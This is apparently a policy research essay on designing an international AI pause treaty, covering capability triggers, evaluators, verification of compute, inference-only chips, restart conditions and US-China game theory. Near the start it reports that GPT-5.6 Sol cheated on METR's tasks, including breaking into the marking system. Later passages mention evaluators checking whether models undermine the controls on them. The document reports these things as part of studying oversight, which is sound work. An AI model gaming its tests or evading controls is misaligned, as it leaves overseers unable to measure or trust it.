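| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None reported | Yes |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. The lowest would have put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest was nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

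If a treaty had set its trigger at 24 hours, OpenAI could have cited METR's standard method and continued, while a rival government could have cited either of the other figures and demanded a halt. The intervals would not have settled the dispute, because both include 24 hours. The outcome would have depended on the burden of proof. OpenAI could have continued if a halt required confidence that the model was above 24 hours, but would have had to stop if continuing required confidence that it was below.

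The treaty could name a scoring rule in advance, but each of METR's three rules has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure lowers the score of the model that most deserves attention, which can keep it under the trigger. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do, although breaking into the marking system is a worrying skill in itself. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

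Another defect of a 24-hour trigger is that METR could not confirm a crossing, even by a model that did not deliberately underperform. METR regards readings above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Negotiators would have to choose a lower trigger or fund longer tasks before the models that can do them exist.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, could not fully automate AI research, and fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgement may well have been right, but a foreign government would have had to trust METR, which relied on scores it had to accept from OpenAI.

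### Four bodies that could decide

A treaty could leave the declaration to the developer, a national AI safety institute, an international panel, or evaluators embedded in the company. None of them has both good access and independence.

| Who declares | Access | Independence | Secrecy | Acceptance by other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete | Lowest, since it pays for a halt | No new risk of leaks | Likely only when it reports against itself |
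| National institute | Wide, if law or agreement provides it | From the company, less so from its own government | Staff with security clearance | Plausible among allies |
| International panel | None today | Highest, if its members balance each other | Hardest, since foreigners would see the model | Part of its purpose |
| Embedded evaluator | Wide, within limits the company negotiates | Partial, since the company picks the evaluator | Company devices and redactions | No arrangement yet |

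Developers know their own models best, and some say this helps them draw out better performance in tests. But they also have the strongest incentive to find that a model has not crossed the threshold. A developer's finding is therefore most believable when it hurts the developer's business, as when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. Other governments would mainly worry about announcements that a model is still below the threshold.

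Anthropic made an announcement of that kind in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. The report is hard for others to check partly because it relies substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how staff use the models, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes. METR had seen some non-public material under its agreements with Anthropic, but a government in Beijing or Brussels would have seen none of it.

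Developers also differ in how much care they take. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. The institute campaigns for a halt, so it is not neutral, but it ranked Anthropic and OpenAI well above those three. A treaty that relied on self-reporting would depend on reports from all of these companies, which work in the United States, China and Europe.

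National institutes, unlike developers, have no product to sell. The British and American institutes have jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which shows that two governments can examine the same model. Scholefield and colleagues describe an arrangement in which accredited private firms run routine tests through the ordinary user interface, while public staff with security clearances run tests that require access to the model's inner workings. They also report a proposal for regional institutes to serve countries that cannot afford their own.

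Britain and the United States are allies, however, and rivals would probably believe some of each other's findings more readily than others. China would readily believe an American institute that stopped an American company, but it would have less reason to believe one that found nothing. If one finding stops everybody, as the wording of Barten's article suggests, findings of danger would also be hard to trust, because a country that was behind could gain from declaring a danger in its own model.

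An international panel could be more even-handed, but the existing models for one are bodies that write reports. Contributors from 33 countries produced the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, and UN members have committed to an independent scientific panel on AI. Some researchers recommend annual or twice-yearly assessments for such work. These could help states agree on what counts as a dangerous ability, but they are much too slow to catch a crossing during training. To declare crossings, a panel would need its own testers inside the companies, and those testers would see the secrets that each government most wants to keep from the others.

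### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators would have ongoing access like an employee's. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge.

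Outsiders had already done shorter work of this kind. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This arrangement was close to the single shared auditor in *Coordinated Pausing*, but nobody had agreed to pause based on the results.

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach was more rushed. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site in total, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. There was so much material that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they consider the agents' judgement significantly worse than that of human researchers. If investigators need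 AI to review an AI's actions, hiring more investigators will solve only part of the problem.

In the pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring over the summer, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had asked them to leave out. METR had worked under a similar restriction when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. It said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information, so METR advised the public not to treat the test as formal oversight.

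Anthropic gives outside evaluators better terms. By mid-October, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing what they cover.

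METR has the highest of three tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work directly, although the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

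OpenAI began a programme of embedded assessments with four organisations on 16 November and announced it in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they may publicly explain the limits of their work. METR will study one large training run. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

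The access falls short of what Altman promised. None of the four can read the company's internal chat, and Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that Transluce cannot publicly share its results on models used only inside the company. Those are the models a halt in development would concern. He also notes that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the first task on Amodei's list.

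Companies have real secrets to protect, and attackers can target evaluators too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That delay is sensible for a software flaw, but it would postpone a pause if the finding were supposed to trigger one, so evaluators would need the right to inform a government at once.

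### Who has to prove the case

Righetti assumes that officials must show danger before they impose a costly halt. Scholefield and colleagues contrast this with *Taking control*, in which Miotti and Akash Wasil argue that developers should provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies in other high-risk industries do. Ideally, a developer would prove that it understood how its system reached conclusions. Miotti and Wasil accept that nobody can do this yet and would settle for a broader risk assessment.

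Developers usually present such evidence as a safety case, in which they list the hazards, work out how each could lead to harm and evaluate their precautions. Once a model passes the capability tests, the developer can no longer argue that it is incapable of the harm, and must point to safeguards or to evidence from the model's behaviour, internal workings and training. Researchers have only begun to develop the last three kinds of evidence.

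The two burdens reflect different views of which mistake is worse. Let *L* be the harm from letting a dangerous model continue, *C* the harm from stopping a harmless one, and *p* the probability that the model is dangerous. Halting is better when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*). A government that halts only when it is 95 percent sure of danger treats a needless halt as 19 times as bad as a missed danger. One that lets work continue only when it is 95 percent sure of safety reverses that ratio.

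Anyone who thinks the danger is human extinction will find the first position very hard to defend. The second also has a problem. The worse the possible outcome, the smaller the risk a government should accept, and no developer can show that its risk is below limits like Barten's 0.002 percent a year.

A treaty could combine the two. If the evidence were ambiguous, such as an interval that includes the trigger, a developer could continue at first but would have to produce a safety case by a fixed date or halt. OpenAI did something similar with Astra when it tightened controls before it was sure. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to explain why GPT-5.6 Sol, whose horizon might have been 11 hours or 71, was safe to develop further.

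Someone outside the company would still need the power to reject a poor safety case. thezvi doubts that a law could specify a risk report that a determined company could not game. METR's rejection of Anthropic's argument in May 2026 shows that an outside reviewer can find a safety case weak without finding the model dangerous. If Anthropic had needed to prove safety, that rejection would have forced it to improve the argument or stop, but it would have had no effect if METR had needed to prove danger.

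Reviews also take time. METR published its review of the February report on 8 May, and its two reviews of the August report on 20 October and 5 November. If the burden of proof were on the developer to show safety, it would have to wait through those weeks before continuing. If it could continue until somebody showed danger, it could spend them training the next model.

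## What would stop, how it would be checked, and when it could restart

Once an AI safety institute has declared that a model meets the trigger and the other signatories have accepted the finding, someone has to order the halt. The companies could agree to stop among themselves, but they would run the antitrust risk that Alaga and Schuett warned of in *Coordinated Pausing*. In September 2026, after several chief executives had called for a slowdown, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal deal that will slow improvements to paid subscriptions, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. That is plausible for a company that slows its own work,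 but an agreement among rivals to stop is much closer to what antitrust law forbids.

An order from governments would remove most of the legal risk, but it would not satisfy smaller developers, who object that any freeze keeps the leaders ahead. David Bellamy, a researcher at an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best American ones, and he expects whoever is ahead when a freeze begins to dominate the market. If the halt applied only above the trigger, smaller developers could at least catch up to that level.

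### What a halt would have to cover

If a pause stopped only pretraining, a developer could keep improving the model that triggered it. Pretraining is an obvious target because it occupies a very large number of chips for months, which makes it hard to hide, and most proposed compute limits focus on it. But *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that this target is going out of date, because companies increasingly raise capability by other means, such as letting a finished model reason for longer before it answers.

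Reinforcement learning would therefore have to stop too, but it is hard to separate from ordinary use of a model. The developer has the model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts and adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Producing the attempts is inference, the same operation as answering a customer. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effects of the industry's shift towards inference depend on whether companies use the extra computing power to serve customers or as part of training inside the laboratory. If a pause covered only the adjustment of the weights, a developer could collect scored attempts throughout the pause and train on them the day it ended.

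Internal use matters because the dangerous model already exists when a capability trigger is met. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that governments would then need to focus more on inference than on training. If the company could keep using the model internally, many copies of it could write code and plan experiments for its successor. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. One way to enforce it would be to make companies spend all their computing power on inference for outside customers, leaving none for unreleased models. The group regards the pause as a stopgap until governments have rules under which training can resume.

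Research on training methods is harder to define, since some of it needs only a few people and few chips. A halt that exempted it would weaken over time, as a fixed compute limit does. If training methods kept improving at the historical rate, a run that took 100,000 chips when the halt began would take about 11,000 two years later.

Leaving chip production out of a pause would not matter immediately, but it would over several years, because factories would keep adding chips that a violator could use, or that everybody could use after the restart. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, governments could control production by watching for new factories, restricting the machines and silicon wafers that factories need, inspecting existing plants to check the number and design of the chips they make, or shutting some plants down.

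A company can end a training run or withdraw staff access to a model within hours, but changing what chip factories make takes far longer. A halt could therefore begin with training and internal use, and extend to chip production if governments expected it to last more than about a year.

### Checking that the others have stopped

Inspectors must catch a violator in less time than it would need to finish a dangerous model. Nuclear negotiators call the equivalent period breakout time. *AI breakout time* argues that setting the trigger at a higher capability shortens this period, because AI models already help build their successors. Getting from 80 to 100 percent of the way to a dangerous capability would then take less time than getting from 60 to 80 percent.

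Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial data as the most feasible verification methods, followed by remote sensing, inspections and devices in the chips. The methods that governments could use soonest reveal the least about what the chips are doing.

Customs and financial records show roughly how many chips a country has bought. Manufacturers and exporters keep their own records, so a government can count chips without the cooperation of the country it suspects. Smuggling makes the count less reliable, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cites evidence that buyers have diverted AI chips on a large scale to countries under American export controls. The count also misses computing power rented abroad. When Washington tightened those controls in 2023, many Chinese developers turned to foreign data centres, especially in Southeast Asia,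 according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). In November 2026 the United States said data centres would need a licence to rent more than a certain amount of computing power to Chinese clients. Alibaba says it is training its next models on its own chips, which may never appear in foreign customs records.

Remote sensing means looking for data centres from a distance, for example with satellites or by tracking electricity use. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for a worldwide halt, says states could identify and monitor all the relevant facilities because AI progress takes so much computing power and electricity. That holds best for the largest sites. A satellite can show that a building is drawing a lot of power, but not whether the chips inside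 are training a model or answering customers' questions.

Checking compliance with a pause would require on-site inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites in 1987 (*Who Can Say No?*, 2026). *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for a temporary pause by the United States and China (Semafor), relies on similar inspections. In the version analysed in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters.

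AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes "whole-lab inspection," in which American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to frontier companies and could read company messages and work logs. It says this would be enough to verify limits on AI development without new technology. Inspectors would have a good chance of noticing forbidden research or internal use, which customs forms and satellites cannot show. They would also see their rivals' trade secrets. OpenAI did not let even the American and British evaluators it admitted in November read its internal chat, so access this broad would require a large change in attitude. Inspectors also could not check sites that nobody had declared or found.

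At known sites, a power meter placed outside the chips can help detect hidden training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes how. In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate together, exchange results and begin the next round, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The method searches the meter's readings for that rhythm, even when the operator has hidden training inside declared inference. In tests over long training runs, it detected most of the disguised runs within a day. Of the disguises tried, only varying the real amount of work in each round made the detector less effective. Because the method targets synchronous training, it would probably not detect a developer using the same data centre to collect scored attempts for later reinforcement learning.

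Devices built into chips could in principle do more. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes chips that confirm their location, and chips whose connections to each other are too slow for the large clusters that frontier training needs. Under a third arrangement, multiparty control, chips would begin a frontier training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically, so any signatory could enforce a halt by withholding its approval. These features would come with new generations of chips, so they would do little about chips already in data centres. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which combines controls on chips, clusters and supply chains into a "Compute Pause Button", acknowledges that its plan depends on technical safeguards maturing in time.

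If governments do not trust the monitoring, they have cruder options. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes states giving each other full visibility into what their chips are running or, as a last resort, switching the chips off and letting a rival's inspectors confirm it. Switching the chips off would also end the economic benefits of existing models, so better monitoring would make a halt much less economically damaging by letting people keep using those models.

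That requires a way to prove that chips are doing only inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* says that, given current training methods, checks would have to meet at least one of three standards. The operator could prove that declared work accounts for more than 95 percent of the chips' computation. It could wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, which would destroy the intermediate results that training depends on. Or inspectors could recalculate the chips' answers to check that operators were not smuggling out training data inside them, and keep the capacity for such smuggling below 0.01 percent. According to the post, no known prototype meets any of these standards.

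For algorithm research, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests applying classifiers to everything users ask AI models and everything the models produce, to detect prohibited research. Because running a model takes relatively few chips, inspectors could be confident only if almost every relevant cluster had the classifiers. The screening would also be expensive, if OpenAI's monitoring of Astra is a guide, and would reduce ordinary users' privacy.

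*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reviews eight proposals for verifying a treaty or building an off switch for AI. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary by its authors, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which governments can't police training runs. If so, inspections would work only until better training methods bring dangerous runs below that size.

### A pause built into the chips

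In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause," which would change the world's stock of chips so that training a new frontier model becomes impractical. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan to Nautilus and, with the economist Barry Eichengreen, in an op-ed in Mint.

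Chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train frontier models, including the kind Nvidia sells today. They would make inference-only chips instead, which run existing models quickly but restrict the operations that training needs. Governments could also have the chips run only approved models. As production of the new chips increased, owners would phase out the old ones so that nobody could use them to restart the race. Holliday points out that the restriction would also prevent a model from training its own successor on such chips.

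The plan relies on the chip supply chain having very few suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on a single German company, Zeiss, for their mirrors. A few governments could therefore control the supply of new chips. China has tried to build the whole chain at home and, according to Fithian, has not come close to succeeding.

Existing chips are harder to account for. Fithian expects governments to find the vast majority of them, because they are expensive and companies leave records when they make them, sell them and claim tax deductions for them. This argument is persuasive for private companies but less so for a cheating government, which controls its own tax office. Other states would have to rely on exporters' records, which have the gaps already described.

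Fithian's main argument that violations could be detected is that they would be large. By his account, training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, and anyone who wanted to go well beyond it would have to hide an even larger operation. He adds that OpenAI has more hardware than all of China. This is reassuring to an American official who worries about Chinese cheating, but less so to a Chinese official, because a single American company already owns enough chips for a serious violation and runs enough real inference to hide it.

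The working group says the pause could last "for a decade or more", depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. By Fithian's estimate, training a model that needs ten times as much computing power as Astra would take about 5 million chip-months (a chip-month is one chip running for one month). Without efficiency gains, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would need about 42 years to train it. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the same site would need about a year and a half if it started three years into the pause, and about two months if it started after five. The site would still need at least a year after a decade-long pause only if efficiency improved by no more than about 1.45 times a year. A halt would probably slow such improvements, but nobody knows by how much. The op-ed acknowledges that hiding a violation could become easier as training methods improve.

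Inference-only chips would also have to be developed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated their feasibility as medium and estimated that they would take one to four years. Some existing inference chips could probably be adapted for training with little effort, and people would try hard to adapt the others once a treaty restricted training. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still listed an inference-only processor as a project for future research, though its purpose there was to stop thieves from copying a model's weights.

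The most restrictive design builds one approved model permanently into the chip. The startup Taalas already sells a chip containing a small Meta model, with 8 billion parameters, according to AI Central's *Hardwired*. At the same density, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 125 chips. Taalas claims very high speeds, which nobody had independently tested when the article appeared. The chip also has some rewritable memory for small fine-tuning additions, so even this model can change a little. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue that a pause would make these chips a better investment, because new models currently make old ones obsolete quickly.

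They acknowledge other weaknesses. Policymakers might lose patience, the census of existing chips might be incomplete, and the companies that owned the approved models could become monopolists unless governments regulated them. They would allow internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. These would help with a gap in Barten's treaty, which has no joint laboratory to produce the evidence for ending a pause. But a preserve would need close inspection, because it would have the chips that everyone else had given up.

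Fithian and Holliday's plan, which is for two governments that both want to pause, would be a slow response to a trigger unless governments had done much of the work beforehand. They would need a register of training-capable chips, tested designs for inference-only chips, inspection rights at chip factories, and agreements with the few countries that supply them. They would also need a way to check the old chips until the new ones replaced them, and a list of models approved for continued use. If inference-only chips took three years to develop and governments began only when the trigger was met, they would have to rely on a cruder rule for those three years, such as using all computing power to serve outside customers. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now. The register is probably the best place to start,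 because each year of delay adds more chips to find.

### Who could end the pause, and on what evidence

OpenAI decided by itself that its safeguards were ready when it resumed training in August and October 2026. *Coordinated Pausing* would replace that judgement with set safety thresholds, but somebody would still have to choose them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives the most detailed treatment of how an agreement between states might end. It assumes that China and the NATO countries sign a compute limit, which they would raise in steps.

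Existing treaties offer little guidance on when a pause should end. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer, and found that none sets criteria for ending the agreement altogether. Their exit clauses mostly cover states that want to leave early.

Finke uses four criteria to grade possible conditions for relaxing a limit. Accuracy ranks first, meaning that a condition is met only when the risk has fallen, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it. Sovereignty, or how much freedom the condition leaves each state, ranks second. The other two criteria are verifiability, meaning that there is no doubt about whether the condition has been met, and whether it has worked in earlier treaties.

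| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Global AI project in place | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
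| Left to a later agreement | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Only progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, scores high on accuracy, but it is difficult to turn into a test. Finke discusses a possible condition based on paid testers who try to make a model give harmful answers. In one exercise, testers spent 3,000 hours and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the organisers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that had accepted the first result would have allowed work to resume while the model could still be made to give harmful answers.

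An absence of incidents is easier to observe, but someone who wanted to prolong the pause could cause an incident. It is also weak evidence that restarting would be safe, because the models in use during a pause are less capable than those that would follow it.

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would keep its ban in place until there is public support and scientific consensus about safety. The consensus condition is close to Finke's idea of asking an expert council. Finke notes that governments could disagree with such a council, for example because they weigh unemployment against extinction differently or are more or less cautious. Finke suggests surveying AI experts in the United States and China on the main risks and the best ways to address them, but expects that their answers today would conflict, with no clear majority.

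The second condition has no equivalent in Finke's table. It gives ordinary people a veto, which seems fair if the danger threatens everyone. A treaty would have to specify whose support counts, who measures it and with what question, and the answer might differ between countries. The two conditions are demanding and hard to manipulate, but no government could tell from the Statement's wording whether they had been met. Scientists might also never agree enough, which would make the ban permanent in practice.

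Finke's proposed agreement would last five years, while a new organisation drafted conditions for restarting that covered rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the draft, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. An extension would need their consent, so a government that wanted to resume development could apparently reject the conditions, refuse the extension and wait for the agreement to end. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, by contrast, has no end date, and its halt could last for decades.

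A party could also withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months. Signatories would therefore have time to respond if an outsider began to build one. Finke would omit the clause if no such outsider existed, since states have used similar clauses in contentious ways. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and many states do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

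Finke notes that a restriction based on dangerous capabilities instead of computing power might not need a separate restart condition. Scholefield and colleagues' pause on a single model comes close to this, because the developer may presumably continue once the model is no longer an unacceptable risk. A halt that stopped everyone after one model failed its tests would still need a separate restart condition, because improving that model would not make the others safe.

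### Why a restart could be abrupt

If governments halt only training, factories can keep making chips and researchers can keep finding better ways to use them. When training resumes, developers can use all the accumulated chips and methods at once. Researchers call the unused hardware a compute overhang.

Suppose a pause lasts five years, during which the stock of chips usable for training doubles every year and efficiency triples every year. At the restart, developers would have 32 times as many chips and get 243 times as much out of each, so their effective compute would be almost 7,800 times greater. In recent years, the effective compute of frontier training runs has grown about twelvefold a year, from fourfold growth in computing power and threefold growth in efficiency. The first models after the pause could therefore represent more than three and a half years of ordinary progress in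 one step. Stopping chip production alone would reduce the jump to a little over two years of progress, and stopping research alone would reduce it to about 1.4 years.

A hardwired pause would further reduce the part of the jump that comes from hardware, because most of the old training-capable chips would be gone by the end and developers would have to wait for factories to make new ones. Raising a compute limit in small steps, as Finke envisages, would also spread out the jump, provided that the first steps took the more efficient methods into account.

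The pause also becomes less stable as computing power grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that a state that secretly broke the agreement would then need less time to reach the frozen frontier, even if the gap between the two countries' models had not changed. In the version of Plan A it studies, the pause runs from 2035 to 2040, so inspectors would need to respond faster in the last year than in the first.

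*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause mathematically and finds that pausing too late can increase total risk. While a company pauses, it keeps running its current model, which carries some risk every month. Afterwards, extra hardware lets the company catch up, so it spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels. In one scenario, a 12-month pause at the beginning adds 0.028 to the paper's measure of accumulated risk during the pause and avoids 0.201 afterwards. A later pause adds more risk because the company is running a more dangerous model. A pause that starts in month 12.8 adds as much risk as it avoids, and any later pause increases the total.

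Catching up quickly is an advantage in this model, but that depends on the assumption that each advance in capability carries the same risk however quickly it comes. If the danger rises more than in proportion to speed, for example because safety researchers have less time to study each new AI model, catching up quickly could add risk, as the paper acknowledges. The result also gives a reason to restrict internal use during a conditional pause, because the risk of waiting comes from continuing to run the worrying AI model.

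## Whether the United States and China would agree to a trigger in advance

American and Chinese companies build almost all frontier models, so an international pause needs at least those two governments to agree. Each would have to stop its own developers because of a finding it might dispute, while relying on a rival it distrusts to do the same. A simple game theory model shows why such an agreement is difficult and what would make it easier.

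### The temptation to keep going

Suppose the agreed trigger occurs, and each government chooses whether to pause or race. The table gives illustrative scores for each outcome, with the American score first.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China pauses, the United States gets a payoff of 3 by pausing too and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. Racing is better for the United States whatever China does, and the same holds for China. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both countries race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both paused.

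If inspectors catch a cheater with probability *p* and the cheater then suffers a penalty *F*, racing while the other side pauses is worth 4 − *pF* on average. This is less than the 3 from a mutual pause when *pF* is greater than 1. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty must exceed 2. If they catch one in ten, it must exceed 10, which is more than twice the value of winning. Weak inspections therefore require a severe penalty, which is hard to impose on a nuclear power.

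The most credible penalty is for the other side to start racing again. A cheater who gets caught then ends up with a payoff of 1 instead of 4, a loss of 3, so this threat is enough to deter cheating if *p* is above one third. That is a fairly low bar, but the threat works only if inspectors discover the violation before the cheater has a lead that the other side can't close.

Penalties don't help much if each government expects the other to cheat. Once both are racing, nobody is left to enforce the agreement, and a government that pauses alone gets a payoff of 0 instead of the 1 it would get by racing too.

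Fear of catastrophe changes the scores. Suppose both governments believe that racing, even by one country alone, could end in a disaster for everybody, which scores −96, or 100 points below winning. If the chance of disaster is *q*, racing alone scores 4 − 100*q* on average. Once *q* passes 1 percent, this is less than the 3 points for a joint pause, so neither government would want to cheat on the pause, even without inspectors.

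They could still end up racing. If China is going to race anyway, the United States risks the disaster whether it pauses or not, and racing gets it 1 instead of 0 if nothing goes wrong. It does better by racing too, unless that adds about a percentage point or more to the risk. Joint pausing and joint racing are then both stable, and each government's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

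The two governments would also need similar estimates of the risk. If Beijing put the chance of disaster at 5 percent and Washington put it at 0.1 percent, racing alone would be worth −1 to China and 3.9 to the United States. China would then keep to a joint pause, but the United States would be tempted to break it. Experts disagree about the risk by far more than this, so it would not be surprising if the two governments disagreed too.

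### Signing while the trigger is distant

Barten wanted governments to sign his treaty long before AI came close to loss of control. At that stage a government can't be sure whose companies the trigger will stop. Suppose the country that is ahead when the trigger occurs would win a race and score 4, the other would score 0, and a joint pause would give each of them 3. A government that gives itself an even chance of being ahead expects 2 from a race, so it should prefer the pause. Once the trigger occurs, the leader knows it is ahead and prefers to race, so it could reasonably refuse a treaty it would reasonably have signed ten years earlier.

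Distance also reduces opposition. No company has to cancel a training run on the day of signature, and the ministers who sign will probably have left office when the duty to halt takes effect. (The benefits of a pause are just as distant as its costs, so waiting makes the treaty easier to sign without making it more worthwhile.)

The argument from uncertainty is weaker for a country that expects to lead. By the same arithmetic, a government that rates its chance of being ahead above 75 percent expects a payoff above 3 from a race and should refuse the agreement. American officials may well be that confident about the next few years. In September 2026, an American model would have been the first to meet a trigger set at OpenAI's Critical threshold.

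Who loses from a halt also depends on how it works. A halt on one failed model would let Chinese companies catch up, while a halt on everyone would preserve the American lead, which Beijing would have reason to resent. However, China may mind less than one would expect from the scores. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, China plans to follow closely behind American models and is most likely to dominate in applying AI, for instance in manufacturing. A halt that let companies keep using existing models would leave much of that plan intact.

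However, a government that readily promises to pause while the trigger is distant may break that promise once keeping it becomes hard. Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause before it had to keep it. In the table, the leader's choice when the trigger occurs is still 4 against 3 after signing, though detection and penalties do change it. Early agreement is therefore most useful if governments spend the intervening years setting up inspections and chip registers, so that *pF* is already above 1 when the trigger occurs. If they sign and then do nothing, only the embarrassment of breaking a public promise will restrain the leader.

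Beijing has reason to doubt how long an American promise would last. Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian retelling of an article in the American journal of that name, describes an unspoken consensus in Beijing that Washington will become more hostile again after Trump leaves office, if not before. Chinese strategists still want to secure concrete gains that a future American president might choose to keep, such as trade agreements and a limit on American arms for Taiwan. An AI agreement signed in the next two years could serve the same purpose, but it would have to survive a change of president that they expect to worsen relations.

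### How long treaties take

Governments would have to start early in any case, because treaties are slow. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970, 20 months later. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate. It opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997, more than four years later, mostly because 65 states had to ratify it first.

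The effective compute of frontier training runs has recently grown about twelvefold a year. At that rate, it would grow about 60-fold in the 20 months that the Non-Proliferation Treaty took to enter into force after opening for signature. A trigger based on the models available during negotiations would be out of date before it bound anyone.

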